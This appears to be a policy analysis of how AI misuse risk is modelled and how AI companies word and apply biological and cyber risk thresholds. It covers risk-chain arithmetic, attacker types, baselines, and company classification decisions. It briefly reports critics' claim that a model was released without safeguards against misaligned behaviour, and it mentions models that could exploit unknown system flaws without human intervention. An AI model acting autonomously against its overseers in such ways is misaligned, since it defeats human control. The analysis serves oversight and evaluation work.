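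For the fifth step, experts consider about five levels of AI ability for each quantity. They are told the hardest test task that a hypothetical model can solve and asked how likely an attacker with that model would be to succeed at a given stage. They first answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from the few people who understand both AI and the type of attack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift for a single scenario. To cover more scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible answers.

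These simulated experts are a weak point. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts' answers closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts, so they don't account for the other group's answers. Jackson and colleagues also warn that using AI models to help estimate the risk from AI models can be circular, especially where no outside data can correct them.

The main advantage of the method is that its results can be checked against events. If a model of cybercrime predicts a tenfold rise in annual damage and no such rise occurs, the modelers have to find the faulty assumption. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" would be consistent with almost any outcome. Biology benefits less from this, since there is no steady yearly toll of biological attacks to compare with a forecast.

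### The risk chain in biology

When Anterola and colleagues applied the six steps to biology, they wrote their expected-harm calculation as:

Risk = N × P × H

N stands for attempts per year, P for the chance of success and H for expected casualties per success. For P, they use a risk chain, a sequence of stages that must all succeed before the scenario ends in harm. Their table of stages lists ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. If pᵢ is the chance of succeeding at stage i, given success at every earlier stage, then:

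P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Even in this short list, it is unclear where the chain ends. The table has six stages, but elsewhere in the paper the first five are the full chain. OpenAI's list, which Anterola and colleagues drew on, also has five stages and stops at release. The right stages may also depend on the scenario. The novice in Anterola and colleagues' scenarios uses a known agent, so an assessor following Murray and colleagues' rule about unnecessary steps might have to leave out enhancement. Multiplying by the probability of a stage the attacker doesn't need would make the attack look less likely than it is.

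Anterola and colleagues develop only the P term for biology and give no values for N or H. They found no record of attacks from which to estimate any of the three, so for now the formula can be used to organise the questions but not to make a forecast.

### The same chain with invented numbers

Suppose a chain has five stages, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. The table shows the effect of four separate changes to this chain.

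| Change | Chance of success | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | – |
| AI makes stage one certain | 0.0004 | 2 times |
| AI raises stage four from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 times |
| The assessor adds a second independent route at stage two | 0.00038 | 1.9 times |
| The assessor ends the scenario before stage five | 0.001 | 5 times |

Perfect help with stage one only doubles the overall chance of success, because attackers already succeeded at that stage half the time. Imperfect help with stage four, where nine attempts in ten used to fail, raises the overall chance much more. Help with a stage whose chance of success is p can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p. A developer could therefore learn little about the overall risk from finding that its model gives flawless advice on an easy stage. A modest improvement at the hardest stage might increase that risk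 a great deal.

The second route at stage two raises the calculated chance of success even without help from AI. If each route works one time in ten, both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance that at least one works is 0.19. Anterola and colleagues think that two of their biological stages have alternative routes, so a chain with only one route at each would understate the risk. But the 0.19 assumes that the routes are independent. If whatever stops an attacker on one route would also stop them on the other, the chance stays at 0.1.

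In the last row, the scenario is shorter but the attacker is no more dangerous. The original scenario ended with harm, while this one ends when the attacker is ready for stage five. Only one in five attempts that reach stage five succeeds, so leaving that stage out multiplies the result by five, to 0.001. An assessor who kept the original scenario but found that AI had made stage four five times easier would get the same result. Readers given only that figure could not tell which had happened.

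An assessor can correct for this by lowering H. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year and a completed attack causes 10,000 casualties. The full chain gives 10 × 0.0002 × 10,000 = 20 expected casualties a year. With the shorter chain, four in five of the attempts counted as successes cause no harm, so the average harm per success falls to 2,000, and the result is still 10 × 0.001 × 2,000 = 20. Taking P from the shorter chain and H from the full one would wrongly give 100. This could easily happen if one team tested how far people got in a laboratory exercise and another estimated deaths from a completed attack.

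A scenario's scope affects relative uplift less than it affects the probability of success. If AI raises the chance of completing stage one from 50% to 100%, the overall chance of success doubles whether the chain has four stages or five. Relative uplift is therefore safer to compare between studies, as long as AI doesn't affect the stages that one of them left out.

AI can also raise N, the number of attempts, without changing P. If twice as many people try because of AI, the expected harm doubles, just as it does when stage one becomes certain. "Attempt" therefore needs a definition too. If someone fails at stage four and starts that stage again, the retry can be treated as a second attempt or as part of one longer attempt with a better chance of success. An assessor who includes it in both N and P counts it twice.

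### Who is the attacker?

Anyone estimating N, P and H for particular people must first decide which people to study. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (*Time*, February 2026; also on RAND's website), Hersman and Nelson argue that AI companies and the organisations around them have concentrated too much on one "lone wolf virus terrorist". They think this focus leaves states and terrorist groups badly under-examined.

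Hersman and Nelson also object to using a pandemic virus as a proxy for all other threats. Chemical weapons, explosives and diseases that do not spread between people involve different technical steps, so a model that does badly on a virus test might still be useful to someone planning another kind of attack. They want separate tests for each. They add that a person who uses AI for a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so a company that watches only for the worst case could miss an early warning.

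Recent attacks give this some support. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) describes extremist groups that have consulted AI about explosives. It also cites law enforcement's statement that the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing of January 2025 was the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. None of these cases comes near most definitions of catastrophe, though a slightly larger attack could pass California's threshold of 50 casualties.

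The companies worry about individuals largely because there are so many of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that few people have both the skill and the wish to kill on a huge scale, and that AI could supply the skill. In an essay quoted by Transformer, he fears that there may be many "malicious (but otherwise average) people" and that, given an easy method, one of them would eventually use it. The definition of uplift also supports the focus on individuals. A state programme already employs experts, so a chatbot that can replace an expert adds less to it than to someone without access to one. The case for focusing on a virus is that a disease that spreads can do harm out of all proportion to the attacker's resources, which is not true of most other weapons.

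Amodei's argument does not exclude experts, however. The same passage warns that people who already have expertise might become able to cause even greater destruction. How the two groups compare depends on all three terms of the formula, as another set of invented numbers shows:

| | Novices | Expert teams |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | 1 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
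| Chance of success with AI | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Casualties per success | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Extra expected casualties a year | 90 | 100 |

AI makes the novices ten times as likely to succeed and only doubles the expert teams' chances, but the extra harm is almost the same for both. The extra harm from novices would rise to 900 if 1,000 of them tried each year, and the extra harm from expert teams would fall to 10 if they tried only once a decade. Nobody has reliable values for these rows, so people who disagree about which attacker matters most are largely disagreeing about N, the number of attempts per year, and tests of AI models provide hardly any evidence about it.

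Hersman and Nelson do not count tests or spending to show how narrow the focus is. Anterola and colleagues' work partly supports their claim, because it holds the target constant, concentrates on infectious disease, and treats state programmes as outside the scope of the companies' thresholds. But it also treats expert teams as a core case alongside novices, so the attention is not all on one person. The scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed in September 2026 were not amateurs either, although nobody has shown that they meant harm.

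Governments have misjudged the likely attacker before. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, senior American officials before 11 September 2001 were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda, despite repeated warnings from the CIA. Hersman and Nelson fear a similar mistake, in which a focus on individuals leads people to overlook governments and groups. The case suggests that assessors should be wary of considering only one kind of attacker, though it does not show which kind to expect now.

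RAND has also used a scenario with many more actors. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject experts. In the exercises, an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Such a scenario is good for testing whether officials can cope with confusion. It would be hard to apply the N × P × H formula to it, because the actors respond to one another and the first disaster is an accident.

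Hersman and Nelson think that neither companies nor governments can choose scenarios well on their own. Companies know their models and can see suspicious user behaviour, while governments have classified intelligence about who might attack. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people with security clearance could use both kinds of information. This might improve estimates of N, but outsiders would have to trust numbers they could not inspect.

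### When the AI uses the tools

A scenario that describes AI as a source of advice may soon be out of date. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, considers AI agents that can plan a task and operate specialised biological software. Its central point is that an agent and the software together may have abilities that testing each separately would not reveal. An assessor therefore could not calculate their combined uplift by adding the uplift measured from each alone.

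The brief separates lower barriers to entry from a higher ceiling of harm, much as Sandbrink did, but one system could now produce both effects. That also makes actor tiers harder to apply. If a novice gives instructions to an agent that chooses and runs the software, the novice's education is no longer a good guide to what the two can do together. An assessor could keep the person in the novice tier and count the agent only as uplift, because moving the person to a higher tier as well would count the agent twice.

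The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' own organisation, discusses expert actors, including states, as well as non-experts. It also raises the possibility that AI agents could carry out parts of the work with little human involvement. Chin classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as intentionally caused by humans. The two views are compatible as long as a person intends the harm and uses the AI agent to cause it. An event without that intent does not belong in a misuse scenario.

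The brief calls its findings preliminary and gives no probabilities, but it establishes that the "role of the AI" field should state which tools a model can use, how much it can do without a person, and whether the baseline includes the same tools without the agent.

### Missing scenarios

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current risk models give only a lower bound on risk, because no list of scenarios is complete. A lower bound can still help a government compare two defences, but it is much less useful for showing that an AI model is safe to release, since the danger may come from a scenario that nobody modelled.

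Murray and colleagues accept that their method favours kinds of attack that have happened before. They think this may be reasonable over the next 12 months, because new kinds of attack are likely to make up a small part of the risk in that period. Their calculations also leave out the usual term for routes the modeller has not thought of, which effectively sets Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category to zero. They did this for simplicity and do not claim to have found every route. Both choices would be harder to defend in biology, where the history of attacks is so short.

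Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates the total when a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and they would model those events separately. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions. If the models' estimates of expected deaths differ but the same defence would prevent the most deaths in each, a government may have enough information to act.

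### Too much detail

Adding detail to a threat scenario cannot make it more likely. "Someone releases a disease in a city" must be at least as likely as "a dismissed laboratory worker releases a disease in a city in spring", because every event of the second kind is also one of the first. But detail makes a scenario easier to picture, so people may judge the detailed version more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

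Hersman and Nelson's commentary criticizes the focus on lone attackers, but it opens with a scene that fits that focus. In 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a sealed container of test tubes to a briefing for officials next to the White House. He said that a chatbot had helped him and that the contents could cause a pandemic "if properly assembled". The demonstration got people's attention and raised a real concern. But assembly would involve an unknown number of stages, each with its own chance of failure, and the test tubes were no evidence of how many people would try.

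Detail can also make an attack look too unlikely. Suppose an expert gives a stage a 0.5 chance of success. A colleague then splits the stage into three steps, and the expert, reluctant to sound too sure about any of them, gives each a 0.7 chance. The product is 0.343, so the estimate has fallen by almost a third without any new information. Murray and colleagues note that experts who estimate small steps separately may each imagine a different method, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that could actually take place. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were sceptical of complex models for similar reasons, and thought that fine detail can give a false sense of accuracy where data are poor.

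### Stages that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the exact overall chance of success if each probability assumes success at all the earlier stages. The result can be wrong if an assessor instead uses averages for a group of attackers with different levels of skill. For example, suppose a scenario has two stages, and half of the attackers are skilled and have a 0.9 chance at each stage, while the rest have a 0.1 chance. The average at each stage is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. The true overall chance is 0.41, because most of the attackers who get through the first stage are skilled and usually get through the second as well.

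Separate actor tiers remove much of this error, which is a good reason to fill in that field first. Some error remains because an AI model that improves at one stage has probably improved at others, so the uplifts tend to rise together. Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities have 10 pairs that might be related and ten quantities have 45, and that most current risk models assume independence. N may also depend on P, since more people may attempt attacks if they become more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues do not yet include this effect.

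### Detail that is itself dangerous

A scenario that explained every stage and ranked every obstacle would be an excellent basis for assessment, but it would also be close to a plan for an attack. This makes it an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Even a table of probabilities could help an attacker by showing which stages defenders considered weakest.

Jackson and colleagues report support for tiered disclosure, in which the public would see general findings and trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios and their numbers. Participants also suggested legal protection for organisations that disclose a risk before anyone has a remedy, since they might otherwise keep quiet. However, tiered disclosure would prevent most critics from checking the stage-by-stage estimates, and a developer could use secrecy to hide a weak assessment as well as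 to withhold dangerous information.

However, a developer can safely publish much of a scenario without describing any method. It can state the actor tier, the target, the general class of threat, the baseline, the limits on time and money, the outcome that counts as success, and whether its chain ends with harm or earlier. Readers would still have to trust the individual probabilities, but they could at least avoid comparing a figure for a four-stage chain with one for a five-stage chain.

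## Do AI companies mean the same thing by their biological risk thresholds?

The largest AI companies broadly agree that a model needs closer attention once it can significantly help people with little training to make a biological weapon. They agree much less about how much help is significant, what to compare it with, and how close to an attack the person has to get. A threshold is in effect a one-sentence threat scenario, and a company that leaves any of these details unspecified can decide them after seeing its test results.

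### The consensus of 2025

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own organisation, compared the safety frameworks of six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) and described an "emerging consensus". The frameworks typically used some version of the same test, which was whether a model could significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

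The Frontier Model Forum found that its members fully agreed only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors, although several also had thresholds for help to experts. It advised companies to use the shared threshold mainly to decide whether to assess a model further or add safeguards, because information alone may not be enough to overcome the practical obstacles to an attack. A model that crosses the threshold therefore does not necessarily make an attack likely.

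The six companies are only part of the industry. Anterola and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined twelve published safety policies in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine. METR concluded that the policies had features in common but that each was unique.

### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four ways to set a threshold. The examples in this table are invented, but the advantages and drawbacks come from the Forum.

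| Type | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model answers 90% of a set of expert biology questions correctly | Easier to measure than risk | Measures harm only indirectly |
| Outcome-based | The model would let a novice carry out a specified attack scenario | Connects the model to a real harm | Realistic scenarios are hard to write and test |
| Risk | The model adds more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of 1,000 deaths | Measures risk directly | Nobody can estimate the numbers reliably yet |
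| Compute | Training took more than 10²⁶ operations | Simple to measure | More computing does not always mean more danger |

Companies most often use capability thresholds, which the Forum regards as a good compromise. But the Forum's description of the consensus covers both capability and outcome-based thresholds, and a model can cross one type without crossing the other.

OpenAI's main biological threshold is based on what a model can help someone do, while Google DeepMind's is based on "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack, how capable they are and how much damage they do, so this wording resembles a risk threshold without a number. Anterola and colleagues point out that the two companies' cyber thresholds differ in the same way, and that one model could meet OpenAI's without meeting Google DeepMind's. In biology, that could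 happen if a model made novices much more capable but hardly any of them wanted to attack anyone.

### The wording, term by term

The companies last revised their thresholds at different times. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It has one threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats both as Tier 2 and Tier 3. Google DeepMind's wording dates from September 2025. For Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the table uses the wording the Forum collected in May 2025.

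| Threshold | Actor | How much help | Baseline | Known or novel threat | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly help" | None stated | Non-novel | Create or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and deploy it |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced team | Replaces a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Novel | Complete the whole process, with possible harm at least comparable to COVID-19 |
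| OpenAI High | Novice with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools available in 2021 | Known | Create the threat |
| OpenAI Critical | Expert, or no person at all | Enables the expert, or does the work itself | None stated | Novel for the expert, regulated or novel for the model alone | Develop the threat, or complete the full technical cycle |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | "Uplift" | None stated | Not stated | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
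| Amazon | Anyone who is not a subject expert | "Material uplift" through expert-level instruction | Other publicly available research or tools | Not stated | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
| Microsoft High | Expert, or medium-skilled person | "Meaningful uplift" | None stated | Novel for the expert, known for the other | Develop and deliver the threat |
| Microsoft Critical | Expert, or low-skilled person | "Meaningful uplift", or significantly lower barriers | None stated | Highly dangerous and novel for the expert, known for the other | Develop the threat, and for the low-skilled person also deliver it |
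| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed | Publicly available research or tools | Not stated | Succeed at complex biological or chemical work |

Most of the companies have an unskilled attacker in mind, but they describe that attacker differently. OpenAI's "novice" has some relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. Amazon's category is so broad that it could include a professor of physics. Google DeepMind describes the attacker's resources rather than their education, so its threshold might cover a biologist with little money but not a wealthy amateur.

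The names of the levels do not match either. Microsoft would rate a model "Critical" if it significantly helped somebody with no technical education to develop and deliver a known threat. OpenAI would presumably rate the same model only "High", because it reserves "Critical" for new threats and for models that can do the work without people.

"Significant", "meaningful" and "material" are vague. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to use their judgement about these words and that this makes companies hard to compare. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is more concrete. It applies when a team could use a model for work that would otherwise require one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds.

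The result a threshold requires can matter more than the adjective it uses. OpenAI's High threshold only requires that the novice create the threat, while Anthropic's CB-1 also includes deploying it. In the previous section's invented risk chain, leaving out the last stage made success five times as likely. All else being equal, OpenAI's threshold should therefore be easier to reach than Anthropic's.

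Anthropic's lower threshold used to be broader. In May 2025 it covered significant help with obtaining, producing "or" deploying a weapon, and it now covers help to create or obtain a weapon "and" deploy it. A model that helped only with production would have met the 2025 wording but does not meet a strict reading of the current one. Under the older version, assessors also had to assume that the attacker had funding and up to a year, and to compare the model with online resources from 2023, but the threshold no longer includes those details. There is no sign that Anthropic relaxed its safeguards as a result, since it promises in its 2026 policy to maintain or improve the protections that go with CB-1.

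The table also shows that OpenAI and Anthropic pair novices with known threats and experts with novel ones. A model that gave trained people a great deal of help with a known disease, but was little use to novices, might therefore not cross any of these companies' thresholds. OpenAI's governance framework puts minor help to experts in its lowest tier, and only Microsoft, at its "Medium" level, has a threshold specifically for an expert with a known threat. Yet in the previous section's invented example, the expert teams caused about as much extra harm as the novices because they were much more likely to succeed.

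### One finding, three answers

Suppose a company recruits science graduates for a harmless exercise that stands in for making a known biological agent. Ten percent finish it with only the tools of 2021, 28% with everything the public can get today, including downloadable AI models, and 30% with the company's new model. The exercise does not test whether anyone could deploy the agent.

Under OpenAI's wording, the model crosses the High threshold because it triples a novice's chance of creating a known threat, from 10% to 30%, which most people would call meaningful.

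Under Amazon's wording, the model does not cross the threshold. It raises the success rate only from 28% with other public tools to 30%, and seven people in ten still fail, so it does not help people "reliably" produce a weapon.

Applying Google DeepMind's threshold requires estimates of how often attacks are attempted and how many casualties a successful attack causes, which the exercise cannot provide. Suppose the model adds 0.002 to the chance that a complete attack succeeds. With 10 attempts a year and 10,000 casualties per successful attack, it adds 200 expected casualties a year. With one attempt per decade and 100 casualties per successful attack, it adds 0.02 a year. An assessor could reasonably call the first result severe and the second negligible.

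All three answers follow the companies' policies, even though they concern the same model. In practice, a company would not rely on one exercise. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, but says that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. More evidence would reduce the uncertainty about the 30%, but an assessor would still have to decide whether to compare it with 10% or 28%.

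### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline compares every model with the tools of a particular year, while a moving baseline compares it with whatever else is available at the time. The two can give very different results. Suppose four models are released one after another, and a company regards a gain of 20 percentage points as significant. The success rate with the tools of 2021 is again 10%.

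| Model | Success rate | Gain over 2021 tools | Gain over the best earlier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 6 points | 6 points |
| B | 23% | 13 points | 7 points |
| C | 31% | 21 points | 8 points |
| D | 40% | 30 points | 9 points |

Model C crosses the threshold if the baseline is fixed, but no model ever crosses it if the baseline moves, even though a novice with model D is four times as likely to succeed as a novice was in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost".

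A moving baseline also makes the result depend on which company releases first. If two companies each finish a model as good as D, the first release adds nine points and the second adds none. Each company can truthfully say that its own release would add little if the other went first.

The fixed baseline has the opposite problem. Once anyone can download model D, a new model with the same success rate still exceeds the 2021 level by 30 points, even though withholding it would barely change what novices can do. The Forum warns that a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long term. The 2021 baseline will also become harder to reproduce, because participants in a 2026 study cannot easily search the internet as it was in 2021.

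Whether a baseline is fixed or moves over time probably matters more than which year it uses. OpenAI's baseline year, 2021, comes before ChatGPT, while Anthropic's CB-2 baseline assumes the attacker can use the best AI models of 2023. If those early models gave attackers little help, as studies in early 2024 suggested, the two baselines are similar.

Both baselines are useful, the fixed one for showing how dangerous AI has become and the moving one for showing how much difference a particular release would make. A company makes a mistake when it treats a small difference from one release as evidence that the overall danger is low. Anthropic has a rule against this, under which its public risk reports are supposed to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if other companies' models pose it too. If those other models are a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the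 board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report.

### What a classification means

Anterola and colleagues collected several decisions that companies made under these thresholds:

| Model | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Provisionally past Anthropic's lower threshold, as a precaution |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Treated as High, as a precaution |
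| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Below Google DeepMind's threshold |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Treated as High |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Still past CB-1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Still past CB-1, but not past CB-2 |

Anthropic came to the same pair of conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, placing it at CB-1 but not CB-2.

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as meeting the High threshold, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model did. OpenAI explains in its governance framework that it sometimes does this because it cannot rule out that a model has passed a threshold. Some of its tests can show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score on them does not prove that the model is above it.

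The table doesn't show that GPT-5 was more dangerous than Gemini 3 Pro, because their developers use different thresholds and different standards of proof for deciding whether a model has crossed one. Suppose two companies each think there is a 30% chance that their model has crossed the same threshold. If one company adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a crossing, and the other waits until a crossing is more likely than not, only the first will classify its model as past the threshold.

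Companies have good reason to be cautious, because if they waited for definitive evidence, it might come from an attack. But a precautionary label contains less information than it seems to, and it soon stops distinguishing between models. Anthropic classified Claude Opus 4 as past its lower threshold in May 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 as past the same threshold 16 months later. That classification alone doesn't show how much biological ability changed in between, so the upper threshold has become more informative.

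### The threshold that models had already met

Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, turned out to be badly worded. Until May 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert teams with moderate resources, to make and deploy weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave such help if this language was taken "at face value". Anthropic still judged that Opus 4.7 had not passed the threshold, because a "very literal reading" did not match the risks the policy was about, and said it would probably revise the text. It also found it hard to be confident about whether a model passed CB-1.

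Anthropic's problem is that a team of experts can get significant help from a chatbot that summarises papers and fixes code, just as it can from a good librarian. If that kind of help were enough to meet the upper threshold, the threshold would apply to nearly every capable model and would no longer distinguish the dangerous ones.

Anthropic (2026) says it changed the threshold a month later to "better track the threat model of concern". To meet the current threshold, a model must be able to replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to novel weapons. A footnote gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes.

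The new wording requires more help from the model, which must replace a world-leading specialist rather than give significant assistance. It also covers less severe harm, since the damage must be comparable with COVID-19 or worse, rather than far beyond it. A model that gave a team useful but ordinary help with a very destructive weapon could therefore meet only the old wording, while one that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would meet only the new wording.

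Anthropic disclosed the problem before changing its threshold, and it published the new version with the changes marked. The new wording is much more specific about the team, the expertise and the baseline. A sceptic could still say that Anthropic moved the threshold when its models reached it. It is also not obvious how anyone would test the new threshold. A direct experiment would need teams with and without one of a few hundred specialists, working for a long time on something close to the real task. Nobody is going to run that experiment because it would be too dangerous.

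The other companies' upper thresholds are also hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had not published an equivalent, and that OpenAI had not said in its published evaluations what result would count as Critical in biology. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI presented its tests as ruling out that level.

### A cyber threshold that only one company had

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models with similar cyber abilities, but their policies led to different formal outcomes. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards, started its Trusted Access programme and published its test results. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated network attack described earlier, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the model's cyber abilities triggered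 nothing under it.

In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but it left the exact threshold for later. It dropped the cyber category in the February 2026 rewrite without having set a threshold, although it continued to test for cyber abilities.

Because Anthropic had not published a threshold in this case, outsiders had no promise against which to judge its decisions. They would have had the same difficulty with a threshold so vague that Anthropic could always say its model was below it. The case does not show that Anthropic was less careful with its model, since a company can restrict access to a model without a threshold that requires it to.

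OpenAI's more concrete cyber wording has been easier to apply at the top level as well. A model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, was at this level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet it, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at Critical in any category. In biology, no company in the table above has moved a model from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding.

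Even concrete wording can be disputed. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High cyber rating, without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that these applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to operate independently for long periods, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In the 2025 framework, that phrase appears in the description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards next to it has no such condition. The text therefore allows OpenAI to argue that a safeguard is unnecessary when the risk it addresses is absent, and its critics to argue that the requirement is unconditional.

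Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching critical levels that had been hypothetical when the company first described them. The rewrite could change the biological thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have thus both reconsidered their upper thresholds at about the time those thresholds started to matter. Companies learn most about a threshold when they first have to apply it, but they also have the most to gain from changing it then.

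### Room for judgement

The companies give practical reasons for not defining their thresholds more exactly. Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that a developer instead make a strong argument that its model will not significantly increase the chance of catastrophic harm. Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter in form. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle of that policy as "if-then", meaning that the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company had also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

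OpenAI similarly makes a "holistic judgment" from all the available evidence, including how reliable each test was. It does so partly because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, so a single round of testing shows only the minimum that the model can do. A company that promised to act only above a score of 80% might have to ignore strong evidence that a model scoring 75% was dangerous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Both companies are thus relying more on arguments, which can include evidence that nobody anticipated.

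Someone has to decide whether an argument about risk is good enough. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to make this decision across the industry. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about its own models in most cases.

Critics think this leaves outsiders with too little to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate"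 made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores involve subjective judgement and measure what companies had written down rather than what they did. They also compared a young industry with ones that have had decades to learn from accidents. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so inexperience does not explain all of the vagueness.

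Anterola and colleagues also complain that companies often use private tests, so an outsider who knows exactly what a threshold means may still be unable to find out whether a model has crossed it. This could put pressure on more careful companies, because a company that interprets its threshold strictly loses customers and gets no credit for its caution if a rival can release a model on easier terms while claiming much the same commitments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 version, similarly criticizes the framework for including almost no information about the tests, which readers have to look for in each model's system card.

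The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The companies are right that no fixed test score could settle whether a model is dangerous. That justifies flexibility about evidence, but not about what the threshold means. OpenAI could keep its holistic judgement and still say whether doubling a novice's chance of success counts as "meaningful". Anthropic could say which baseline applies to CB-1. Both could do this without deciding in advance which tests to use.

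The law currently gives AI companies little reason to define their thresholds precisely, because a more precise threshold makes it easier to prove that a company ignored it. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

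## Is the disagreement about words or about evidence?

A precise threshold makes a company's promises easier to check, but someone still has to find out what its models can do, and the studies that try seem to contradict one another. In February 2026, one team reported that AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems, while another found no significant difference between novices with AI and novices without it. Both could easily be right, because they measured different things and called both "uplift", so that part of the disagreement is about words. Much of the rest would remain under any definition, because there is little data and careful people can interpret it differently.

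### What each study counted

Anterola and colleagues describe one of the early tests, which RAND ran in 2024. People playing attackers drew up plans, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since much more capable models have replaced the ones RAND tested.

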